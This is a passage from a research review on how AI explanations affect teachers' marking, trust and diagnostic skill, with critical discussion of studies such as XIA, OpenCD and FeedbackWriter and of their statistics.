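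Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it gives 100 high-confidence marks and 90 are correct. With staged explanations, teachers would fix about 5.7 of the 10 errors and spoil 4.5 of the correct marks, raising the number of correct marks to about 91. With summaries, they would fix 6.4 and spoil 11.7, lowering it to about 85. Both totals assume that a teacher who changes a wrong mark always replaces it with the right one. In this example, staged explanations produce more correct marks overall but leave more students with an uncorrected AI error.

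One teacher's comment suggests why teachers missed those errors: "AI is using the correct rubric and guideline here." The teacher inferred that the mark was probably right too. But a marker can apply a correct rule wrongly, and a rubric can look official without suiting the question. Seeing the rubric lets a teacher catch TC-MAG's most common kind of error, but only if the teacher checks the rubric itself as well as the steps that follow from it.

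Teachers rated the summaries slightly higher for trust and ease of understanding, but accepted more marks with the staged format. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the summaries led to more reliance.

The staged format seems to have been most useful on longer questions. Marking unaided was the fastest option for answers worth one or two marks, but the slowest for four-mark questions. When teachers opened the AI's mark on a longer question and then changed it, they took 15 to 20 seconds longer with summaries than with staged explanations, perhaps because with a summary they first had to reconstruct the reasoning. However, teachers chose which answers to mark themselves, so they may have kept the easy ones.

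These results are based on few decisions. Fourteen teachers marked 32 answers each, giving 448 decisions, or about 112 for each combination of format and confidence, and fewer once the self-marked answers are removed. A seven-point difference in how many wrong marks teachers changed could be due to a handful of answers. The researchers also selected the questions to balance correct and wrong AI marks, so errors were probably far more common than in normal use, which may have made teachers more alert.

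Every teacher who saw an AI mark also saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether either format is better than no explanation. Geniebook, the education company that funded the study, employs two of the three researchers and all 14 teachers, and may have a commercial interest in automated grading.

### Written reasons in other marking tasks

*When AI explains in natural language*, a 2025 experiment by Li, Shan and colleagues, comes closer to ordinary marking. According to Claire Labs' short summary, *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, the experiment compared written explanations with highlighting of the words that most influenced the AI's output. Educators were much more satisfied with the written explanations and more willing to use them. Written explanations also showed more promise for accuracy, but the gains were not statistically significant.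 Similarly, in the work on praise, written reasons changed what people did without clearly improving their answers.

Educators may also decide that explanations take too long to read. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues showed seven university teaching assistants a prototype that gives a written reason for each criterion it assesses in an essay. Each reason was short, but four of the seven worried about the total amount of reading. This was a design session, not an experiment, so nobody measured how long the reading took.

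### A larger trial without results

The registered trial by Goulas and colleagues would test written reasons on far more teachers. It compares no AI grade, an AI grade alone, and an AI grade with a one-sentence reason and some context. Teachers mark several short pieces of invented student work in about nine minutes. The researchers plan to measure the marks, trust, perceived fairness and workload, and whether AI grades make different teachers' marks more alike.

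No results are out, although the researchers expected to finish by the end of January 2026.

The trial may also be too small to detect an effect like the one for praise. The plan is for 500 teachers in each group. If each teacher sees one wrong AI grade, and two-thirds accept it when it comes without a reason, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 8 points in that share. It would have only about an even chance of detecting an increase of 6 points, which is roughly how much written reasons raised errors on wrong verdicts in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The chances would be better if each teacher marked several pieces with wrong grades, but the registry entry doesn't give the number. The entry also describes random assignment both by teacher and by piece of work, so it is unclear whether each teacher stays in one group.

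## Surveys and interviews: what teachers trust and which judgements they keep

The experiments described so far recorded what people did with an AI's output. Other researchers have used questionnaires and interviews to ask teachers what they think of it. The answers can show what a record of decisions can't, such as why a teacher won't let an AI mark a quiz at all. But several of these studies treat greater trust as a success, whether or not the AI deserves it.

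### Explanations in terms of chemistry or data

Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance of AI*, studied how 41 chemistry teachers responded to AI recommendations with different kinds of explanation. They measured how well the teachers understood the explanations, how much they trusted the AI and whether they accepted its recommendations. Teachers who scored higher on one of these measures tended to score higher on the others. The teachers found explanations in terms of chemistry easier to understand than explanations in terms of data.

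Suppose an AI sorts a chemistry class into groups and recommends different practice for each. An explanation in terms of data might list questions 5, 8 and 9 as the ones that most affected a student's grouping. An explanation in terms of the subject might be "These students can balance an equation but can't yet use it to work out how much of a product they will get." A teacher can plan a lesson from the second explanation, but with the first they would have to look up the questions and work out what those have in common.

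An earlier paper, *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron, 2024), shows how researchers produce a data-based explanation. The researchers used software to sort high school students into four groups by which of 13 chemistry questions they got right. They then trained a second model to predict each student's group from the same answers, and calculated how much each question contributed to the prediction. Questions 5, 6, 8 and 9 mattered most for both group 1 and group 3, but group 1 had mostly answered them correctly, while group 3 had mostly got three of the four wrong. The list of important questions is therefore of little use unless the teacher also sees how each group answered them.

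The list may not be entirely faithful either, because it describes the second model rather than the software that formed the groups. The second model put about 92% of new students in the same group as the software did.

Most of the 12 teachers interviewed for that paper still found such explanations useful. Some wanted them in words instead of a chart. One teacher said of the overall ranking of questions, "I have to try it myself to trust it."

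The 2025 study builds on Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model of trust in automation, which divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, and situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of a particular system, including how well it has performed and how clearly it presents its output. A teacher might be wary of software in general, rely on it more with thirty answers left to mark, and come to trust one program after weeks of sensible scores. Feldman-Maggor and colleagues propose that clearer explanations improve understanding, which leads to more trust and then to more acceptance.

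Their results fit this account but don't show which comes first. Teachers may find an explanation clearer because they already agree with the recommendation. The study also found that acceptance depended on the teachers' views about teaching and on whether they expected the system to reduce their workload.

### When more acceptance is a gain

Greater acceptance helps students only if the recommendations are right. None of the three measures in the chemistry study depends on whether they are, and the paper's abstract doesn't mention any deliberately wrong recommendations. If the study included none, a teacher who accepted everything because the chemistry sounded plausible could get the same acceptance score as one who checked each recommendation.

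Explanations that refer to the subject matter could help teachers check AI assessments. A chemistry teacher, for example, can compare a claim about balancing equations with what students wrote. But such explanations could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on praise, written reasons led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

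People can also prefer one explanation to another that teaches them just as much. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* describes earlier work, not involving teachers, that compared explanations of the form "A because of B" with explanations of what would have changed the decision. People trusted the AI more when they saw the second kind, but both kinds helped them equally to predict its decisions.

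Trust studies have some value because a teacher who rejects every AI output gets no benefit from the good ones. Suppose a teacher makes the right choice 70% of the time without AI and ignores an AI that is right 80% of the time. If an explanation persuades the teacher to follow half of the AI's recommendations, picked at random, the teacher will be right 75% of the time. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same change lowers the teacher's accuracy to 65%. Raising acceptance therefore makes sense where the AI is known to do better than the teacher, but a study of acceptance can't establish whether it does.

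It is also uncertain how many of these teachers an explanation would win over. *To Advance AI Use in Education, Focus on Understanding Educators* points out that educators may resist AI because it doesn't explain itself, or because of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's. An explanation addresses the first problem but may do little to reduce algorithm aversion.

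### What predicts trust in six countries

*What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 508 school teachers about educational AI in general. The teachers rated their agreement with nine statements about trust, seven about benefits and nine about concerns. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

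| Country | Teachers | Trust | Benefits | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 99 | 3.71 | 3.97 | 3.14 |
| Brazil | 41 | 3.69 | 4.02 | 2.91 |
| Japan | 87 | 3.35 | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Sweden | 111 | 3.21 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| Norway | 102 | 2.98 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| United States | 68 | 2.93 | 3.43 | 3.66 |

These averages may not represent each country's teachers, because all the Americans worked in one school district in New York State and the Norwegians came from five schools. The answers also date from November 2022 to June 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

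Perceived benefits and concerns together accounted for 49% of the variation in trust. Some overlap is expected, since someone who agrees on a questionnaire that AI can help teachers will probably also say they trust it.

Teachers who considered themselves knowledgeable and confident about AI in education reported more trust in it. Each extra point of self-rated confidence was associated with 0.16 points more trust, after adjusting for country, age and other characteristics. Teachers with a more accurate idea of what AI is also trusted it more. Both associations became small and non-significant once the analysis included perceived benefits and concerns. These teachers may trust AI more because they see more benefits and have fewer concerns.

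The survey tested teachers' understanding of AI by asking which descriptions fit it best. Teachers gained credit for choosing "an algorithm for making decisions based on big data" and lost credit for choosing "autonomous robots". A teacher could get full credit without being able to catch a wrong score, such as 5 points for an answer worth 7.

Age, gender and level of education did not predict trust. In the Greek experiment by Goulas and colleagues, however, the AI label seemed to make younger and more educated teachers correct harsh scores less. Teachers who report the same level of trust may therefore differ in how readily they defer to the AI, though neither result is firm and the two studies covered different countries.

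A teacher who learns that an AI often misjudges partly correct answers ought to trust it less on those answers. Viberg and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising both teachers' understanding of AI and their trust in it so that schools will adopt it. Some questionnaires also make it hard for teachers to say that understanding an AI better might lower their trust. One in *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of AI lesson planning in Indian schools, includes a question about whether teachers will trust an AI tool more as they better understand how it makes decisions, though the most sensible answer would be that it depends on what they find out.

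A single trust score can also hide mixed feelings. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* that teachers tend to see both benefits and risks in AI instead of being simply for or against it. Asking which tasks they would hand over to AI is therefore more useful than asking for an overall trust rating.

### What teachers in Punjab hand over

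*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) reports interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in the Pakistani province of Punjab, held between March and October 2026. It classifies how much of each task each teacher would give to AI. Most of these teachers used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the province had issued no official guidance for them. The table shows six of the tasks.

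| Task | Would accept an AI draft or more | Ideas or checking only | No AI | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Feedback to students | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Learning objectives | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The researchers call the pattern standard-anchored delegation. A teacher hands over part of a task when a standard outside the AI, such as a textbook, rubric or answer key, defines a correct result and the teacher can check the AI's work against it. One computer science teacher had an AI write a twelve-question paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI to write questions because he could compare each one with the textbook before any student saw it. Teachers who explained when they would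 accept AI marking said they would give the AI a rubric or marking criteria first.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only if they let people verify an answer. In the interviews, teachers needed a standard, and needed to know how to apply it, to do this. Farooq and colleagues therefore suggest that AI tools ask for the textbook or rubric before producing anything, and display each output beside the relevant passage. They have not tested whether this design helps teachers catch errors.

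Learning objectives seem to differ from the other parts of a lesson plan because teachers use them to judge those parts. A teacher can check whether an activity helps students learn to expand brackets, but first someone has to decide that students should learn this. Of the nine teachers who would accept AI drafts of lesson plans, eight either excluded AI from the objectives or limited it to minor help with them, and the ninth's position was unclear.

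None of the 13 teachers accepted AI-drafted objectives, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. The interviewers asked only about using AI to format objectives, so teachers had little reason to say whether they would accept a full draft. One researcher also did all the classifying, and no second person checked it.

Eleven teachers chose to give encouragement themselves rather than leave it to AI. No rubric can define the right thing to say to a particular student, and some teachers thought the words should come from a person anyway. One biology teacher had a similar concern about grades. The teacher used AI to analyse students' marks question by question, but would not let a forecast based on those marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital, because the AI had no information about the illness.

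Two teachers would accept AI wording for encouragement. One first gave the AI the relevant personal details, and the other weighed its suggestions against the student's situation. Farooq and colleagues count this knowledge of the student as a standard too. This makes their theory harder to disprove, because almost any task a teacher hands over will appear to have a standard if whatever the teacher knows about a student can serve as one.

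### Quizzes with answer keys that teachers still marked themselves

Four of the five private-school teachers would accept AI marking of quizzes, but only one of the six government-school teachers would. Three of the other government-school teachers ruled it out completely, although their quizzes had answer keys that defined the correct result, which should make marking easy to hand over.

The government-school teachers who explained their reluctance mostly talked about how students would see their use of AI. One mathematics teacher regarded marking as the teacher's own work and expected students to see AI marking as a shortcut. Another, who would use AI only for checking, expected students to conclude that a teacher who admitted using AI did not work hard. Better explanations of the AI's marks would not remove this objection, because these teachers did not doubt that they could check the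 marks.

Other research suggests that students do care who decides. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of junior high school students, explanations made both teacher and AI scores seem fairer. But with or without an explanation, students accepted a teacher's decisions more readily than an AI's. The study compared decisions made by a teacher with those made by an AI, whereas the teachers in Punjab were thinking about marks that a teacher had checked with AI help.

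The one student in the Punjab interviews would accept feedback in an AI's words if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but not if the teacher had pasted it in unread. Farooq and colleagues suggest that teachers could tell students what they checked and changed, instead of just disclosing that they used AI. Such a note might also encourage teachers to check the AI's feedback, though nobody has tested that.

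### The time and knowledge that checking takes

The mathematics teacher who ruled out AI marking taught classes of 50 to 70 students and had lost a month of lessons to duties such as polio campaigns and elections. This teacher used AI sparingly, but predicted that colleagues returning to such a backlog would use it without thinking about the consequences: "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive."

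Checking AI marks takes much longer for large classes. If each mark takes 15 seconds to check, a ten-question quiz takes two and a half hours for a class of 60 but 25 minutes for a class of ten. A private-school teacher in the study, who insisted on giving the AI a full rubric even under time pressure, taught classes of 6 to 12. Teachers with large classes, who have the most to gain from AI marking, may therefore have the least time to check it.

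Farooq and colleagues also rated institutional support as strong for four of the five private-school teachers but none of the six government-school teachers. At a charity-run school, a coordinator reviewed teachers' AI-assisted work, so teachers did not do all of the checking themselves.

Teachers also need subject knowledge to check an AI's output, and output that looks finished can keep them from noticing gaps in what they know. One experienced science teacher used AI to prepare an unfamiliar mathematics topic, and the lesson failed twice before the teacher went back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook first and uses AI only after understanding the topic.

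The vice-principal of one college banned teachers from using ChatGPT after it gave a wrong answer that contradicted the textbook, but some continued to use it informally. A ban like this keeps teachers from benefiting from correct answers and may make them less willing to ask a colleague to check a doubtful one.

### What educators asked for in an essay-marking tool

Keulemans and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium asked educators and other specialists what an AI essay marker should show. Their prototype used GPT-4o to score short essays in which first-year students argued for and against a claim about teaching. They held sessions with eight experts in educational technology and seven in human-computer interaction, then showed the prototype to seven teaching assistants.

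The educational technology experts worried that the AI would judge essays by its general knowledge instead of what the course had taught. They asked for a way to upload course materials, and the prototype now cites these in its reasons so teachers can open the source. They also wanted to know how well the system performed and how certain it was about each score. The other group preferred to see the AI's certainty as a coloured graph rather than a number, and wanted teachers to confirm the score for each criterion separately.

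The citations may be the most useful of these for checking the AI's assessment. If the AI takes marks off for a misused concept, the teacher can compare the essay with the course's definition. Separate confirmation is less certain to help, because a teacher can tick a box without reading anything.

The teaching assistants liked the design and appreciated the explanations in principle, though several worried about the amount of reading. The group agreed they would not use a tool that took longer than marking by hand. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), by contrast, teachers rated longer and more detailed explanations as more effective. The difference may be due to the task, since a long explanation of one student's progress can be welcome, but even short reasons for every criterion take a long time to read across many essays.

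Some assistants saw grading as part of their professional role, and one called it a duty and a right. They were more open to using AI for feedback during a course than for final grades, and five of the seven wanted the tool to help with feedback. One wanted a different order of work, saying "It's not the AI first, it's the teacher first." The researchers are considering a version that shows the AI's score beside the teacher's and lets the teacher hide the AI's. Hiding the AI's score until the teacher has scored the work would prevent anchoring, but would also lose much of the time saved.

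### What teachers say and what they do

Three of the Leuven assistants thought AI could save time on language and referencing style, but wanted a person to judge the content. One said of language and referencing scores, "You can almost blindly accept it." They still preferred to leave language to the AI after the researchers told them that it agreed with human markers less on language than on content. This may be a reasonable way to save effort if language carries few marks, but it means the assistants planned to do the least checking on the scores where the AI differed most from human markers.

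Teachers who say they would question an AI may not do so when they are marking. The Greek teachers had a low opinion of AI grading, yet on average they corrected harsh scores less when they thought the scores came from an AI. The teachers in Punjab described what they did or would do, but were not observed doing it. All 18 people interviewed there, including the administrators and the student, spoke of teacher review as a condition of using AI. We can learn from the interviews what they consider responsible, but not how many errors teachers catch.

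Farooq and colleagues suggest that future studies record both the AI's output and the teacher's edits. Researchers could then see how often teachers change something, but they would also need to know which of the AI's marks were wrong.

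## Training studies: whether explained diagnoses improve teachers' own judgement

After reading an AI's explanations of a hundred marks it gave, a pre-service teacher may have learned to spot a misconception about brackets unaided, or only to predict the AI's assessments. The two are hard to tell apart while the teacher can still see those assessments, because in both cases the teacher's marks move closer to the AI's.

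To separate the two, researchers have to take the AI away before the final test and judge the teacher's diagnoses by a standard that doesn't come from the AI. They also need a comparison group with the same amount of practice, since people improve with practice anyway. The closest study of teachers, from 2022, tested AI feedback on trainees' own reasoning, not explanations of an AI's diagnoses.

### Learning to diagnose with XIA

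Wei and colleagues built XIA partly as a training tool. They tested it in a single online session with 21 pre-service teachers in China, who had about half a year of school experience on average. They randomly assigned seven teachers to each of three groups: one without a tool, one with statistics such as each question's difficulty, and one with the statistics and the model's reasoning.

First, everyone estimated how well two high school students had mastered several mathematical skills, using only the students' answers. All three groups, including the one that would have no tool, then had the same short lesson on the statistics behind such diagnoses and explored the full version of XIA. The final test used new students and different questions of similar difficulty.

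In the full version, a teacher sees a written diagnosis with the evidence for it, next to a diagram that links each answer to the skills behind it. Clicking on a question switches the student's answer between right and wrong and shows the new estimate. One participant had attributed a student's correct answer to luck, but decided that the question "actually mattered" after switching the answer to wrong.

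Another participant thought a student's mastery was 30%, but began to doubt this when XIA's counterfactual explanation showed that a student at that level would have got everything wrong.

That doubt may have been misplaced. XIA calculates the chance of a correct answer to each question, and Wei and colleagues describe using a cutoff such as 50% to convert these chances into right and wrong answers. With that cutoff, a student who has a 40% chance on each of three questions is shown as getting all three wrong. But if the chances are independent, the student will get at least one right 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). One correct answer is therefore weak evidence against the teacher's estimate, though the display makes it look decisive. Showing the 40% chances instead would avoid this problem.

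### What the participants said about themselves

Participants answered the same questionnaires before and after the training, on a scale from 1 to 7. The questionnaires measured reflection (how much they think about whether their assessments capture what students can do), self-regulation (how they plan, monitor and adjust their assessments) and assessment awareness (their beliefs about what assessment is for). The table shows the average gains.

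| | No tool | Statistics | Statistics and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Self-regulation | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Assessment awareness | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The group with the full tool gained significantly more than the group with no tool on all three measures, but significantly more than the statistics group only on assessment awareness (p = 0.018). The statistics group made most of the gain in reflection and self-regulation without any explanation of the model's reasoning.

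All of this took place in one session, so the answers can't show a lasting change in how anyone assesses students. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A short test of assessment knowledge could have provided firmer evidence, but everyone got full marks, which left no room for improvement.

In the interviews, participants who had used the full tool described weighing the difficulty of each question and checking their judgements against the evidence. One had assumed that a student hadn't revised, until the explanation suggested that the question might be badly designed. A teacher could apply that lesson without the tool, but the same participant also said, "now I calibrate with the platform information", which describes relying on it.

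People in the group without a tool also reported changes. One had relied on intuition and the share of correct answers, but now paid more attention to which skills each question tested. The introductory lesson alone may have prompted this. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of explanations from the effects of the lesson, the practice and the time spent exploring XIA.

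### Smaller errors and two problems with them

Wei and colleagues also measured how far each participant's estimates of mastery were from a reference value. The table gives the average distance in percentage points.

| Group | First test | Final test | Change | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 14.8 | 13.5 | −1.3 | 0.55 |
| Statistics | 17.6 | 14.3 | −3.3 | 0.45 |
| Statistics and reasoning | 16.5 | 10.2 | −6.3 | 0.009 |

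Only the group with the full tool improved significantly, but its improvement was not significantly larger than that of the group without a tool. The published p-value for this comparison is 0.46, which looks like a mistake, because each group's results imply a value of about 0.08. Each group had only seven people, so the estimate is imprecise. By the same rough calculation, the full tool could be anywhere from 1 point worse to 11 points better than no tool.

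The reference values came from the same type of model that runs inside XIA, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. One participant wondered why the estimated mastery stayed at 70% when every answer was correct. If the longer record put the same student at 75%, a newcomer who switched from guessing 95% to copying XIA's 70% would cut their error from 20 points to 5. They might have learned only that this model gives cautious estimates, and the student's real mastery could even be closer to 95%.

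The researchers checked the estimates against the share of questions each student got right. This check supports the order in which the estimates rank students but not how high the estimates are, because estimates of 40%, 50% and 60% rank three students in the same order as estimates of 70%, 80% and 90%. A better check would compare the estimates with students' results on new questions that the model hadn't used.

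The other problem is that participants could probably use XIA during the final test. Wei and colleagues don't say so directly, but all three groups had explored the full tool beforehand, so their access could have differed only in the final test. If so, the 6.3-point improvement is a gain in assisted accuracy. If XIA had been off for everyone, the three groups would have had the same training, and any difference between them would be due to chance. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that explanations improved anyone's ability to diagnose without the tool.

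It doesn't show complementarity either. Wei and colleagues don't report how close XIA's estimates came to the reference values, so participants might have done as well or better by copying XIA.

### Trainees and misconceptions about evolution

A diagnosis is easier to score when the researchers have written the student's answer themselves. Fiedler, Schönle and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting pre-service teachers' diagnostic skills*, using a simulated biology class. The 107 pre-service teachers diagnosed 3,153 explanations of evolution from virtual students, or about 29 each.

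The trainees could sort the explanations into broad categories but struggled to name specific misconceptions, especially when an answer mixed correct science with a mistake. For example, a student might write, "Giraffes with longer necks had more young, and their necks kept growing because they needed the leaves." The first half describes natural selection, but the second explains a trait by its purpose, which biologists call a teleological misconception.

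Some trainees worked without a chatbot, some had one that answered biology questions, and some also had a second that commented on how they were working. *Measuring and fostering diagnostic skills in biology teaching degree programs* (Fiedler and Harms), written by the simulation's makers, describes these functions. A trainee could ask the first chatbot what a teleological misconception is and get a standard answer. If a trainee called on the same virtual student three times, the second might suggest comparing different students.

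Trainees consulted the chatbots more when they had both, but neither arrangement significantly improved their accuracy. Accuracy did depend on how mentally demanding the trainees found the task and on their pedagogical content knowledge, which includes knowing how students typically misunderstand a topic.

The study isn't a direct test of explained diagnoses, because these chatbots did not diagnose the answer on the screen and give their reasons. It suggests that offering a definition is not enough, since a trainee who can define a teleological misconception still has to recognise one inside a mostly correct answer.

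In early studies of the simulation, trainees were sometimes much better at judging a student's overall level than at analysing individual answers. According to Fiedler and Harms, trainees correctly identified every element in only 25% to 40% of answers, but on evolution they assigned 67% of the virtual students to the right overall level. A student's overall level is the one that appears most often in their answers, so a trainee can misjudge several answers and still get the overall level right. Trainees did worse on other topics, assigning the right overall level to 47% of students for experimentation and 24% for argumentation.

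In tests by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, large language models also had the most trouble with partly correct biology answers, so new teachers may be least able to correct an AI on the answers it is most likely to misjudge.

### Feedback on the trainee's own reasoning

In the 2022 trial, researchers in Cambridge and Munich asked 178 trainee teachers in Germany to assess six fictional pupils from schoolwork, behaviour records and conversations with parents. Before seeing any feedback, the trainees decided whether each pupil had a learning difficulty such as dyslexia or ADHD and explained why. Half then received a model answer written by an expert, and the others received AI feedback on what they had got right and what they could improve.

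The AI was much simpler than today's chatbots. The researchers had trained it on earlier trainees' answers to detect whether a response contained certain key points, and it then selected blocks of text that people had written in advance.

Afterwards, everyone assessed two more pupils without feedback. The University of Cambridge reports these average scores for reasoning, meaning how well trainees used the evidence to support their diagnosis:

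| | Expert's model answer | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees working alone | 33% | 43% |
| Trainees working in pairs | 35% | 45% |

The trainees gave better reasons for their diagnoses on a test taken without the AI, so this is a gain in unaided performance. But the AI feedback had no major effect on whether they correctly identified who had a learning difficulty.

The feedback may have taught trainees to mention more of the relevant evidence without changing how they weighed it. In marking, the equivalent would be a teacher who writes better comments but gives the same scores. Mentioning more evidence would still help these trainees, because teachers in Germany leave formal diagnosis to specialists and need to describe clearly what they have noticed.

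The 10 points are the advantage of individual feedback over a model answer, not over practice alone. A human tutor might do as well or better. The follow-up tests came straight after the practice exercises, so they don't show how long the gain lasted.

### OpenCD and its 90.3%

*OpenCD* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing how first-graders think about numbers. The children drag objects, draw, write and talk on a tablet. One girl, asked to show 46, used two blue squares marked 20 and three yellow circles marked 2. Her answer is correct, but a teacher might want to know that it doesn't use tens and ones.

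The system uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a set of fixed rules to turn such responses into a mastery level for each skill. A teacher can click on a skill to read the reason for its level, then check the diagnosis by replaying the child's responses.

To evaluate OpenCD, the researchers collected 271 responses from 16 children and had it diagnose each child on 20 skills, for a total of 320 diagnoses. Two teachers with 27 and 28 years of experience first rated the children without seeing the AI's results. They then reviewed its diagnoses separately, met to settle their disagreements, and judged 289 of the 320 (90.3%) "completely reasonable".

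The figure measures how often two experts accepted the AI's diagnosis after reading it. That is an easier test than matching the diagnosis the experts made on their own, because a teacher who gave a level of 4 can still consider a 3 reasonable. The experts rated the children first, which gave them some protection against anchoring on the AI's answer.

In the other 31 diagnoses, OpenCD placed the child too low in 18 and too high in eight. In nine, it wrongly reported that there was too little evidence. Zheng and colleagues see this caution as a safety feature because it prompts the teacher to look again, but it could also lead a teacher to spend time on something a child already understands.

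The 90.3% does not measure how well an ordinary teacher diagnoses children with OpenCD's help. In a second study, 20 primary school teachers each analysed 12 children's responses with OpenCD and 12 children's responses to a different type of task without it, and wrote a report each time. They found the work less demanding with OpenCD and were more confident in their diagnoses (p = 0.008), but their ratings of how well they had understood individual children did not differ significantly (p = 0.53).

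The researchers compared the teachers' own ratings but not the accuracy of their reports. They could have checked the reports against experts' assessments of the same children, which they already had. Without that check, the extra confidence could reflect better diagnoses or just the reassurance of having an AI agree.

### Teachers' reports of learning and dependence

Several teachers believed OpenCD had taught them something. One had assumed a child with a blank page had no ideas. The AI's analysis prompted the teacher to look at the recording, which showed that the child had worked out something correct and then erased it. An experienced teacher who had looked through many of the AI's analyses said, "I noticed my own accuracy and granularity improved too." Another reported thinking more systematically when she later analysed children's work without the AI.

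Other teachers described becoming dependent on OpenCD. A less experienced teacher said, "I would involuntarily follow the AI's line of thought", and found it hard to think of alternatives. The ten teachers with six years' experience or less reported relying on it more than the ten with eight years or more (p = 0.048). That may be sensible if they had more to learn from it, but they would also be less likely to notice its mistakes.

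Eleven of the 20 teachers said they made their own judgement first and then used the AI to check it. One of those eleven also appears in the paper as an example of relying mainly on the AI's summaries instead of the children's work. People may describe their own habits inaccurately or use both approaches at different times.

Zheng and colleagues warn of deskilling, meaning that novices might fail to develop their judgement and experienced teachers might lose some of theirs, but they did not measure either effect. Half of their teachers used OpenCD first and then worked without it, while the other half did the reverse. Comparing the accuracy of the two groups' unaided reports could have given an early indication of deskilling, though only over less than a day. None of the studies described here followed teachers through months of AI-assisted marking and then tested them without the AI.

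### Errors that outlasted the AI

An experiment with medical students shows how working with an AI could harm later judgement. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 students to classify images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the answer. Everyone had to classify at least five of six practice images correctly before starting.

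Half the students then classified 60 images with labels from a simulated AI. The AI was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light, and always right otherwise, for an overall accuracy of 83%. The other half classified the same images without help. Finally, both groups classified 25 new images without the AI. The students were never told whether their answers were correct.

| Errors | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
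|---|---|---|
| Images the AI got wrong, with the AI on | 35% | 1% |
| The same type of image, after the AI was gone | 26% | 1% |
| Other images, with the AI on | 0% | 1% |
| Other images, after the AI was gone | 0% | 2% |

On the images the AI got wrong, using it raised students' error rate by 34 percentage points, and 25 of those points remained after the AI was removed. The students had the correct rule throughout, and those who never saw the AI almost never made this mistake. On the other images, the AI group did slightly better than the other students, even without the AI's help (p = 0.012), so working with the AI seems to have both improved and damaged parts of their judgement.

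Students also repeated the AI's mistake on images it had never labelled. These images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither label was right. Students who had used the AI chose the label it had wrongly given to the 40/60 images 76% of the time, compared with 39% for students who had not used it. The AI users who made more errors after it was gone tended to rate it as more helpful (a correlation of 0.63), so asking them whether they had benefited would have been misleading.

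A marking AI could have a similar effect if its errors follow a pattern. The grader in the proof course often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than it was. A new teaching assistant who reviewed hundreds of its marks might start to do the same, even on work the AI hadn't graded. Random errors would be less likely to become a habit.

Teachers who discuss marks with colleagues and hear complaints from students have more chances to notice a bad habit than these medical students did. The experiment also tested them immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade within days. It studied students learning an artificial task rather than professionals losing a skill built up over years.

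Vicente and colleagues gave their participants labels without explanations. An explanation such as "more light cells, so positive" might have exposed the error, because it would have contradicted the rule the participants had just practised. A plausible-sounding explanation might instead have taught them the wrong rule more thoroughly.

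## Trials of ways to divide the work between AI and teacher

In most studies so far, the AI gave a diagnosis, a person accepted or changed it, and the researchers varied what the person saw alongside the diagnosis. A school can also change the order in which the AI and the teacher work, or decide that the teacher won't read some answers. Researchers have tested several such arrangements, but few tests involved teachers marking ordinary schoolwork, and fewer still checked whether the final marks were right.

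### AI drafts that teaching assistants edit

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students wrote two essays, on topics such as the effects of a tax on farmers' water use, and revised each after getting comments. The teaching assistants judged the essays on 35 criteria, such as whether the student explained that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax.

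For the first essay, the researchers randomly chose which assistants would use FeedbackWriter, a system built on GPT-4o. The groups swapped for the second essay. Assistants without the AI's suggestions worked on a similar screen with the same criteria and the same stock of comments from earlier years.

FeedbackWriter goes through three steps for each criterion, and the assistant can change the result of every step.

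| What the AI does | What the assistant can do | What the assistants did, over 703 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the sentences that bear on the criterion | Move or resize the highlight | Moved it 11 times |
| Judges whether the essay meets the criterion | Reverse the judgement | Reversed 2,747 judgements and kept 21,523 |
| Drafts a comment | Insert it, edit it, ask for another, use an old comment or write a new one | Inserted 3,141 AI comments and 1,348 old ones, and edited 806 of these |

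The comment box is empty until the assistant inserts something, so no AI comment reaches a student by default. But the AI's judgement on the criterion appears from the start and stands unless the assistant changes it. If the assistant reverses the judgement, the draft comment also switches between praise and a question about what is missing.

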